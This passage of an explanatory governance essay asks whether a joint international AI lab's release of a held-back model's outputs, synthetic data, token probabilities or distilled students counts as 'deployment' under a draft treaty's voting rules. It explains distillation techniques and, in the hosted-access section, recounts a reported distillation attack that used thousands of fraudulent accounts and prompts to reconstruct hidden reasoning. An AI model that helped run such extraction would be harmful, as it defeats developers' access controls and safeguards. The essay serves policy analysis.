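# Does exporting an AI model's outputs, synthetic data or distilled versions count as deploying it?

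## Why does it matter what a joint AI lab calls deployment?

A joint AI lab is a frontier AI project that several countries own, fund and govern under an agreement. Frontier projects work on the most capable models of their day. A board of the countries' representatives votes on what the lab does, and some proposals set a higher voting threshold for deploying a model than for ordinary business. Deploying a model usually means making it available for people to use. But outsiders can also benefit from a model without using it, because the lab can run it privately and share its answers, the training data it generates, or a smaller model trained on that data. Whether the higher threshold applies to those transfers depends on how the agreement defines "deployment". No published proposal for a joint lab appears to settle this, so any answer has to rely on evidence about narrower questions, such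 as how much capability this material carries and how existing rules treat it.

Governments have started to build joint labs, so far on a modest scale. France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December 2026, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The lab will be a non-profit whose shareholder is a consortium of states. Initial funding is over €1 billion, and operations are due to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The founders promise open science and hope companies will grow out of the results, but their launch statement does not specify licences for results, models or weights. Those licences will determine what universities and companies outside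 the project can reuse, as Libnanews pointed out.

### What a lab has that outsiders might want

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to set the strength of each connection in the network. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes two ways of releasing a model. A lab can release open weights, which anyone can download, or keep the weights closed and let outsiders query the model through an interface without seeing them. With hosted access, the model stays on the lab's own computers, so the lab can refuse a request or switch the service off.

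An output is anything a model produces when it runs, such as an essay, a computer program, a mathematical proof, a score for an essay or an action in a web browser. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace is also an output. Outputs become synthetic data when someone collects them to train another model. Developers increasingly use synthetic data in the later stages of training, where it saves a good deal of human labour.

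Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The student's developers need only the teacher's outputs, not its weights. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the technique can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights stay closed. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, since it needs an existing teacher.

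A held-back model is one that the lab has paused or has not approved for deployment. The lab's staff may still use it to do research, write code or generate data, and all these transfers begin with that internal use.

### The voting rule in the Forethought draft

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, set out a detailed voting rule in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. His note includes a plain-English draft treaty for a US-led project with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He offers the draft as a best guess, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and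 has no current plans to take the work further. Unlike most proposals of this scale, though, it is concrete enough to test against cases.

Members have votes according to their equity. Most decisions need a simple majority, but major decisions need two thirds. The draft treaty lists nine major decisions. Three concern what leaves the project: when to deploy a model, when to release a model's weights, and whether to give a private company intellectual property and the ability to commercialise it. The other six cover the choice of contractor, limits on the document that sets the AI's values, membership, the standing of non-members, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty.

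Neither pausing a model nor lifting a pause is on the list, so on the text as it stands, a simple majority can do either. The list may not be complete, since MacAskill introduces it with the word "include". Stopping is therefore easier than deploying, which suits his aims, because he wants the project to have room to slow down and thinks that even pauses of a few months could be very valuable. But a simple majority could also restart work on a model that it had no power to deploy.

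Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains why the list is so short. It argues that most of the benefit of an international project comes from giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the US runs things day to day. It also argues that this makes the plan more feasible and less likely to become bureaucratic. Exactly what the list covers therefore matters a great deal, because the US decides everything else.

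Other designs apply the higher voting threshold earlier. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a board of technical experts for a project under the US government alone. The board would need a supermajority to put a model into internal use, give it access to further systems or data, or resume training after a pause. A simple majority would be enough for lower-risk, reversible choices, such as using a new evaluation technique. The board could also approve internal use for some purposes and not others, so it could vote on whether a model may write training data for outsiders before the model had written any. Under MacAskill's rule, the first vote might not happen until the data is ready to leave the project, and there might be no vote at all.

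### How the votes add up

In the draft, the US holds 52% of the equity. The other eight founders share 15%, a little under 2% each on average. Another 10% goes to all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked member countries. The last 23% is for sale in stages to non-founding members. These can be countries or companies, but companies get no votes.

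The US has a majority by itself, so it can approve anything that counts as ordinary business without its allies' support. Everyone else together has at most 48%, so nothing can pass if the US opposes it.

The two-thirds threshold is harder to work out, because it depends on who buys the 23% and on whether the 10% carries votes. MacAskill includes the 10% in his breakdown of how votes are distributed, but his treaty text lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members and not for non-members in good standing. The figures below cover the 10% both with and without votes. They assume that equity without votes isn't counted in the total and that the US buys none of the 23%.

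| Who holds the 23% | Do good-standing countries vote? | Total voting equity | US share of votes | Extra equity the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If companies hold the whole 23%, the US has 52 of the 77 voting points. That is more than two thirds, so it could deploy a model even if every other member objected. The same is true on the project's first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23%, as long as unsold equity carries no votes.

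This result is fragile, because the US reaches two thirds by itself only while total voting equity is 78 points or less. It needs a partner once other countries have bought more than one of the 23 points if good-standing countries vote, or more than 11 if they don't. If countries hold all the equity and all of them vote, the US and its eight fellow founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point above the two-thirds threshold.

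MacAskill based his model on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, but Intelsat's original rule did not have this weakness. The US started with 60.1% of the votes under the interim agreements of 1964, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Fourteen important decisions needed the US votes plus another 12.5% from other members. For some of them, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement. Because the rule required votes from other members, the US could not satisfy it alone, however large its shareholding became.

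MacAskill's summary and his table of proposals do include a safeguard of this kind. In both, a major decision also needs agreement from two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, so the US needs at least five others to agree. The treaty text omits this condition and bases major decisions on vote share alone. The omission looks more like an oversight than a change of mind, since MacAskill presents the treaty text as a more detailed version of the same proposal, but nothing in the note confirms this.

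How much the classification matters depends on whether deployment requires founder consent. If it does, any four founders can block a deployment, even if they own only 7 or 8% of the equity between them. Classing a transfer as ordinary business instead then cuts the number of founding governments that must agree from six to one. If founder consent isn't required and companies hold the 23%, the classification changes nothing, because the US wins either vote.

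### A word without a definition

The draft treaty defines "safe", "secure", "beneficial" and "AGI", but not "deploy". Its definitions of "safe" and "secure" cover only models. A safe model has gone through extensive testing and cannot help rogue actors with catastrophic plans, and a secure model is one that nobody can steal or realistically make unsafe. A file of reasoning traces is not a model, so neither definition applies to it.

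One clause lets countries in good standing buy hosted access to models that the project has chosen to open up, and trade for new products that AI has developed. Only the right to hosted access depends on a decision to open the model. A government that wanted to sell the work of a held-back model could cite this as evidence that the treaty treats products and deployment as separate.

I doubt the clause can bear that much weight.

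MacAskill mentions products in a list of rewards for good behaviour, without saying who would approve a sale. He may have meant only the products of models already in service. He gives no examples, and the word "product" would fit both a new drug and a training set for another country's model.

Borrowing a definition from elsewhere doesn't solve the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deployment as making an AI system available for its intended use, either internally or externally. Read literally, this means a lab whose engineers write code with a held-back model has already deployed it, and would have needed the stricter vote before they started. Publishing the model's proofs would not count as deployment, because readers of the proofs don't get to use the system.

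The draft also lacks a procedure for sorting requests into ordinary and major ones. Adding a definition later would take a two-thirds vote, because it would amend the treaty. Interpreting the existing wording is not on the list of major decisions, unless it counts as enforcement. If the board settles such questions by simple majority, the US would control the outcome.

A very broad definition would also cause trouble, because a research lab produces outputs all day. Forethought kept the list short so that other governments would not have to agree on daily business. If every theorem, bug fix and chart from a held-back model needed the consent of six governments, the board would either do little else or start approving requests without reviewing them properly.

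### Three requests before the board

An invented case makes the choice easier to see. A joint lab has adopted MacAskill's rule, founder consent included. It has a held-back model whose weights stay on the lab's own machines, and nobody outside can query it. Three requests reach the board:

- The lab's mathematicians want to publish 300 proofs that the model has written.
- One member government wants 800,000 of the model's reasoning traces, to train a model of its own.
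- The lab's engineers want to release a student model with 32 billion parameters (another word for weights), which has learned from the held-back model's outputs. At two bytes per parameter it is a 64-gigabyte file, small enough for a memory stick.

None of these would move the held-back model's weights or let an outsider run it. But the draft's wording fits some of them better than others. The student is itself a model, and the draft treats releasing a model's weights as a major decision, so read literally it would send the engineers' request to the stricter vote whatever "deployment" means. The engineers might answer that this item is about the project's frontier models, not a small derivative. The proofs look like products that AI has developed.

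The traces are harder to classify, because they are not weights, and the item on intellectual property concerns private companies, while the recipient here is a government. The project also might not get a second chance to object, because members need its permission only for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a threshold that it can change. If each trace is 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), training an existing 32-billion-parameter model on one pass through all 800,000 traces would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 1/650,000 of the threshold. The member could therefore train its student without asking anyone, and the board would vote only on handing over the traces.

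## What can leave a lab while the weights stay inside?

In the invented case, the proofs, the traces and the student model leave the lab by three different routes. A lab can also let outsiders query the model, use it to grade another model's work, or share the probabilities behind each token the model writes. The table lists six channels, ordered roughly by how much of the model they carry. The order can't be exact because volume matters as well as type. For example, ten million hosted answers carry more of the model than a hundred training examples do.

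| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Who can use it | Can the lab take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results | A problem | A proof, a program or a drug candidate | Anyone with the skill to apply it, with no AI needed | No, once it is public |
| Hosted access | Outsiders' questions | Answers, one at a time | Anyone with an account | The lab can end access, but users keep the answers they saved |
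| Synthetic training data | Prompts that the lab chooses | A file of worked answers | Anyone with another model and the computers to train it | No, once someone has a copy |
| Scores and preference labels | Another model's answers | A mark for each answer, or a choice between two | Developers who are training a model | The lab can stop marking, but past marks remain |
| Token probabilities | A text by either model | The odds the model gives to each possible next token | Developers who are training a student, most easily one with the same vocabulary | The lab can stop supplying them, but the student keeps what it learned |
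| A finished student | The teacher's outputs and an existing model | A new model, usually smaller | Anyone with suitable hardware, if the lab releases the weights | Only if the student stays on the lab's machines |

### Finished results and hosted access

A finished result transfers little of the ability of the model that produced it. Mathematicians who read a new proof learn one theorem and perhaps a technique, but the proof won't produce the next theorem for them. The result may still be valuable or dangerous in itself. A chemist who has the structure of a drug candidate can try to make the compound without AI, and the lab can't withdraw the structure after publishing it.

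Results become useful as training data once somebody has enough of them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA's report on its 550-billion-parameter open model, describes a set of about 100,000 samples of code for graphics chips. Other models wrote several candidate programs for each task, and NVIDIA compiled and tested them, rejected the ones that failed, and kept the fastest of the rest. An engineer could use each of the remaining programs as is, and NVIDIA used them all to teach a model to write more. The 300 proofs in the invented case are a small set compared with NVIDIA's proof data, which has 82,737 samples made from 5,751 problems.

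Most people would call hosted access deployment. It also lets users build a training set by saving the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three rival developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was around 670 exchanges per account, so a modest cap on each customer's use would have done little to stop them. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

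Hiding the model's reasoning doesn't fully close this route either. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed answer. This reconstruction may differ from the original trace, but a developer can still train on it. Anthropic competes with all three companies and uses the same post to argue for export controls, so its claims about their motives deserve some caution. It traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, which outsiders can't check.

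A joint lab could vet its users more carefully than a company with a mass market. But vetting would help little in the invented case, because the member government asking for traces openly wants to train a model. If the board refused the traces but gave that government unlimited hosted access, the government could collect something similar itself.

### How a developer makes synthetic training data

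Synthetic data usually takes more work than saving whatever a model happens to write. NVIDIA's pipeline for reasoning data is a good example, because *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives volumes for most of the steps. The aim was to train a specialist in maths, science and programming, starting from a version of NVIDIA's own model:

1. NVIDIA chose the prompts. For maths, it took an existing collection of problems, dropped the easy ones and kept 95,164.
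2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another company's model, generated solutions. It attempted the problems both by written reasoning alone and by reasoning with tools.
3. A third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared each attempt with a reference answer. NVIDIA kept only the attempts that it judged correct, which left 545,431 examples, or between five and six per problem.
4. NVIDIA mixed these with other material to reach 40 billion tokens of model-written text. Science took up 23.5 billion, maths and proofs 9.45 billion, competitive programming 4.05 billion and general material 3 billion.
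5. It trained the specialist on one pass through the mixture, then continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely.

A recipient of such a file gets more than a sample of the teacher's ordinary behaviour, because the developer has already done a good deal of selection. For science, NVIDIA generated four solutions to each problem, and sixteen for the harder ones, then had the judging model grade them. The file leaves out the failed attempts, which a reader might have learned to distrust.

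The volumes can be far larger when synthetic data goes into a model's early training. The Korean company Upstage used 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens in a corpus of 19.7 trillion, according to its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Upstage also had a model write the questions. Most were trivial at first, so Upstage built a second model to judge difficulty and retrained the first to write harder ones. A held-back model could write hard questions for outsiders in the same way, without giving them any answers.

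Filtering can also remove signs of where the data came from. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a dataset that DeepSeek-V3.2 generated to train models to use a computer's command line. Its developers deleted prompts that shared a run of 14 tokens or words with the test they planned to use. They also deleted "identity leaks", passages that reveal which model produced the text. Both steps are sensible, but they would leave a joint lab with less evidence if it later wanted to know whether an outside model had learned from its traces.

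### Training on the teacher's written answers

With the file in hand, the student's developers train it to find the teacher's text more likely. Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For this method, *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives a loss that amounts to the following:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{s} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the teacher's answer of $s$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of answer tokens before it. The probability that the student assigns to $y_t$, given the prompt and those earlier tokens, is $q$. A token adds only 0.1 to the loss if the student already assigns it a probability of 90%, but 4.6 if that probability is 1%. Most of the learning therefore comes from tokens that the student was unlikely to produce.

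The method goes back to *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), which applied it to machine translation. The researchers trained a large translator, used it to translate the training set, and trained a small translator on those translations. The formula for training the small translator doesn't use the large one's weights or probabilities, so the member government in the invented case could train a model on the traces alone.

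### Scores and preference labels

A model can also help train another by judging its answers. It scores each answer or picks the better of two, and reinforcement learning then uses those judgements as the reward. Anthropic reported that some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which made Claude a reward model.

The judge's quality matters because models learn to exploit a weak one. NVIDIA saw more of this as the models it was training became more capable, particularly when the judge was smaller. It responded by building a judge on Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. This judge reads two answers, scores each and ranks them. A held-back model stronger than anything outside the lab would be attractive as a judge, even if it wrote no text for the recipient.

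Each judgement carries very little information. A pass-or-fail verdict is at most one bit, however long the answer, so a million of them would fit in 125 kilobytes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, compares learning from such verdicts to learning chess by playing without a coach, where you find out whether you won but not which move lost the game. The student model has to search for good answers itself, which takes a lot of computing.

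### Token probabilities

To choose each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities show which other tokens were likely, but the written answer includes only the chosen ones.

Distillation began with the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) studied models that classify images and sounds. It pointed out that a model has only a tiny chance of mistaking a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but is still far more likely to make that mistake than to mistake it for a carrot. A student model trained on these probabilities learns which things resemble each other, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

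The trouble is that a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so the rest barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by adding a temperature, $T$, to the usual conversion formula:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the student's logit for option $i$, $q_i$ is the resulting probability, and the sum runs over every option $j$. The normal setting is $T=1$, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. If three tokens have logits of 6, 3 and 0, their probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2% at $T=1$. At $T=3$ they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the two less likely tokens together hold about a third of the probability.

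The student then trains to match the teacher's softened odds:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for option $i$, computed from its logits at the same temperature. Raising the temperature shrinks the training signal by a factor of about $T^2$, and multiplying by $T^2$ restores it. Where the correct answer is known, Hinton and colleagues added a second term, usually with a much lower weight, that rewards the student for giving that answer. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1. NVIDIA still uses a close variant of this loss, with $T=2$, to train a small part of Nemotron 3 Ultra that drafts several tokens ahead.

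A student model can learn about a subject that was left out of its training examples. In one experiment with handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised about 87% of the threes in the test, and most of its errors came from a learned bias against answering "3". After the researchers corrected this bias, it recognised 98.6% of them. It had learned about threes from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits. The model was tiny by today's standards, and the researchers tuned the correction on the test results, so the experiment is only a warning about training on a teacher's probabilities.

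A lab could share a model's text but keep its probabilities private. Distillation would then be less efficient but still possible. As Thinking Machines Lab explained, text sampled from a teacher model gives an unbiased estimate of its probabilities, so training on enough of that text optimizes the same objective as training on the probabilities themselves.

### On-policy distillation

Both text and softened odds usually come from passages that the teacher wrote or the developer picked. A student trained only on these may struggle after a mistake the teacher would never make, because it has seen no examples of how to recover. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher grade text that the student writes. Thinking Machines Lab compares training on the teacher's answers to watching a chess grandmaster, and on-policy distillation to having a coach rate every move you make.

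The developer first connects the student's training program to the teacher. The student attempts a problem. The teacher reads the attempt and returns one number for each token, the logarithm of the probability that it would have given to that token. Training then makes the student less likely to write tokens that the teacher found improbable. The quantity it reduces is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's odds are from the teacher's:

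$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here, $q$ and $p$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the same token, $y_t$, after the same prompt and preceding tokens. $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}$ is an average over text the student generated. The word "reverse" refers to this average, since the forward version averages over the teacher's text. If the student's probability for a token is 50% and the teacher's is 1%, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9. If the probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero.

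Thinking Machines Lab illustrated the grading with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A small student model treated the question as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The larger teacher model penalised the tokens that began each error in reasoning. It didn't penalise the final answer, which was wrong but followed predictably from the preceding text. A pass-or-fail mark could not have located the mistakes.

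The method has spread quickly. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites four recent reports on frontier models that use several teachers at once to combine specialists in a single student. NVIDIA combined more than ten specialists, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve into one model fit for deployment.

Developers disagree about how much the teacher needs to reveal. Solar Open 2's student learned from the teachers' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, as did the student in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA tried matching the probabilities for either the whole vocabulary or only the most likely tokens. It found no improvement over using one number per token, and worse results on some tasks that involve acting on a computer. If NVIDIA's finding holds more widely, a joint lab would gain little protection by revealing only that one number per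 token.

On-policy distillation also has limits, since it works best when the student can already produce roughly the right kind of attempt. NVIDIA's final model learned much less from its reasoning specialist than from most of the others. NVIDIA attributed this to skills that the specialist had learned from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's text and the student had never seen. Before grading began, NVIDIA briefly trained the student on the teachers' kind of data, which helped a good deal with computer tasks. The channels work better together, so a board that assessed each request in isolation could underestimate their combined effect.

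This channel gives a joint lab more control than a data file would, because the teacher has to grade text that the student writes during training, and that requires a live connection the lab can cut. But the held-back model, acting as the teacher, writes nothing itself, so a rule about "what the model writes" wouldn't cover this channel.

### A finished student

Apart from hosted access, a finished student model is the only one of these channels that gives outsiders a working model. They don't have to train anything, and they can ask it questions that nobody at the lab thought of. If they hold its weights, they can also modify it or use it to train other models.

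Hinton and colleagues invented distillation largely to make deployment practical. Their large models were too slow and expensive to serve to many users, so they transferred the knowledge to smaller models that were faster and cheaper to run. Labs still do this routinely, as Anthropic noted, to offer customers cheaper versions of their models. If a joint lab released a distilled model (the student) but held back the original (the teacher), it would be using the technique for its original purpose, and it would be hard to argue that it had deployed nothing. Whether it had also deployed the teacher is a separate question.

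A model can also descend from another through intermediate models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the text used to train NVIDIA's reasoning specialist, which then graded the final Nemotron 3 Ultra. A rule that covered only models trained directly on a held-back model's outputs would not cover one separated from it by an intermediate model.

### Why file size is a poor guide

It is tempting to rank these transfers by their size. Suppose the 800,000 traces in the invented case average 5,000 tokens each and a token takes up 4 bytes of text:

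$$800{,}000 \times 5{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 16 \text{ gigabytes}$$

A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1 terabyte, so the traces are 1.6% of its size. If each trace were 10,000 tokens long, the length used earlier to estimate training compute, they would fill 32 gigabytes.

These assumptions are reasonable but not precise. Upstage's two sets of simulated tool-use sessions average about 8,000 and 17,000 tokens per sample. The 11.2 million samples in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project to build Portuguese-language models, average about 830 tokens. At those lengths, 800,000 samples would take up 2.7 to 54 gigabytes. On Korean text, Upstage measured 3.2 to 4.8 bytes per token, depending on the vocabulary.

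| Item | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A million pass-or-fail verdicts | 1 bit each | 125 kilobytes |
| 800,000 traces | 5,000 tokens each, 4 bytes per token | 16 gigabytes |
| The student in the invented case | 32 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 64 gigabytes |
| A held-back model | 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte |
| Full token probabilities for the same traces | Solar Open's vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, 2 bytes per probability | 1.6 petabytes |

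The item in the last row is over 1,500 times the size of the model that produced it, but it doesn't contain 1,500 times the capability. Developers can reduce the storage needed by keeping only the most likely tokens, as Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* describes, or avoid it by computing the probabilities as they train. They can also shrink the weights. Nemotron 3 Ultra takes up 1.1 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, but NVIDIA also released a version that stores most of its weights in a 4-bit format, at about a quarter of the size. Synthetic data can take up more space than the model it trains. Upstage's 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens would fill about 18 terabytes as text, nearly 90 times as much as Solar Open at 2 bytes per parameter.

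A transfer's value depends on what the recipient already has. A model's weights must encode all its abilities, including its grammar and general knowledge. Traces can leave most of that out because the recipient's own model supplies it. NVIDIA's model had already trained on 20 trillion tokens before its reasoning specialist trained on the 40 billion in the new mixture, one five-hundredth as many.

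The same file can therefore teach one student a great deal and another nothing. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on text the model had written itself, the model learned nothing new and became slightly worse at following instructions. In another experiment, the lab brought a student close to its teacher's maths score using 5,120 graded attempts at a single problem. If the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens and the grade for each token took 2 bytes, the teacher sent back about 51 megabytes. The conditions were unusually favourable because the teacher was a version of the same model with extra reinforcement learning, so the student only had to learn what that training had added.

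A small file can also contain the result of a search that took a great deal of computing. Thinking Machines Lab argues that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into finding good strategies, and that distillation passes on only the strategy that worked. It compares this to science, where a discovery may take years but other people can learn it from a written explanation. However, the traces cover only the tasks that someone chose to prompt for, while a person with the weights could also prompt the model on tasks that nobody had thought of before.

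Limits on outgoing data are still useful because they make the weights harder to steal. A 100-gigabyte limit would prevent someone from copying the terabyte model in one go, but it would leave room for six copies of the 800,000 traces.

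## How much of a model's capability do its outputs carry?

You can't tell from the size of a file how good the recipient's model will become. To find out, researchers test a student before and after training and compare both scores with the teacher's. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, express the result as the share of the gap that the student closes:

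$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

If a student rises from 20% to 50% on a test where the teacher scores 80%, it has recovered half the gap. The share is negative if training makes the student worse. It also depends on the test, so the same student can recover most of the gap in maths and much less in science.

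### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether anyone could match ChatGPT cheaply by training an open model on its answers, as many people in the industry then believed. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mainly from conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. Crowdworkers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which were ChatGPT's. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

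The students did far worse on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, which tests knowledge of the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Adding more conversations didn't help, and the students didn't improve on general knowledge or coding either.

The student models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Where ChatGPT wrote a list, a student model did so 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. GPT-4 judged 98% of the trained model's answers to be authoritative in tone, up from 57%. In one example, a student's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. If style can mislead crowdworkers, a joint lab's board shouldn't judge a transfer by reading a few of the student's answers.

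In the same paper, models did much better when trained on a few thousand ChatGPT outputs on the tested subject than on a far larger general collection. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and trained the models on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20 to 27, closing 64% of its gap with ChatGPT, and the 7-billion-parameter model closed 36%.

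Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from its original training, and that fine-tuning on a modest amount of data mainly helps it use knowledge it already has. They expected improving the starting model to help more than adding imitation data. Their student models were weak by later standards and were trained on ordinary chat answers rather than the long reasoning traces that many models now produce.

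### Students of a reasoning model

Two years later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran an experiment very close to the member government's request in the invented case. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company generated 800,000 samples with its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, then fine-tuned six smaller open models using only those written samples. DeepSeek left out a further stage of reinforcement learning that it thought could have improved the smaller models substantially, so their scores are probably lower than a determined developer could get.

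The table gives scores as percentages. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 difficult problems from an American school mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a broader set of competition problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
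| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning instead of distillation | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

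The 32-billion-parameter student, with a twentieth as many parameters as its teacher, came within about seven points of it on AIME but was further behind in science and programming. The smallest student did well on MATH-500, but its programming score was about a quarter of the teacher's.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems for over 10,000 steps (last row of the table). The model reached 47.0% on AIME, 25.6 points below the distilled student. Training on the teacher's samples therefore improved the score more than this large amount of reinforcement learning did. More reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that distillation can replace it everywhere. They think that going beyond the frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale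 reinforcement learning.

### A thousand examples

Much smaller, well-chosen collections can also work. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They then cut these to 1,000. To select most of the final set, they dropped any question that either of two open models could already solve, spread the rest across many subjects, and favoured questions with long reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the final set took 26 minutes on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

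The student went from solving 8 of the 30 AIME problems to solving 15. Gemini, its teacher, solved 18, so the student closed 70% of the gap. The student solved 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. That improvement didn't come from the teacher, so 70% is the fairer figure. Even without it, the student scored slightly higher than a closely related model that DeepSeek had trained with a long reinforcement-learning run.

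The choice of examples made a large difference. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, students trained on them did about 30% worse on AIME on average. Students trained on all 59,000 examples did not do substantially better than those trained on the chosen 1,000. Not all the answers had to be correct. By the researchers' automated grading, only 53.6% of those in the final set were, and the researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

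The Qwen model had probably learned most of the maths already, and the 1,000 examples taught it to work through a problem at length and check itself. This follows the explanation that Gudibande and colleagues gave in 2023, and it is more plausible than the idea that the examples contain 70% of what Gemini knows about competition maths. On this view, outputs do more to bring out abilities a model already has than to give it new ones.

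The government that receives such a file gets a model that solves 15 problems instead of 8, even if a board concludes that the file transfers very little. The argument does imply that traces from another teacher might have brought out the same ability. In that case, less of the gain would be due to the held-back model, and withholding its traces would achieve less.

### Why a better teacher can make a worse student

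If outputs simply carried the teacher's ability, a better teacher would always be preferable. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that it isn't. They trained many pairs of teachers and students, from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, where a lower loss means better predictions of the next token. The following formula fitted the students' losses to within about 1%:

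$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-c_0}\,\bigl(1+r^{1/f_1}\bigr)^{-c_1 f_1}\,\bigl(A\,N_S^{-\alpha'}+B\,D_S^{-\beta'}\bigr)^{\gamma'}, \qquad r = \frac{L_T}{d_1\,\widetilde{L}_S}$$

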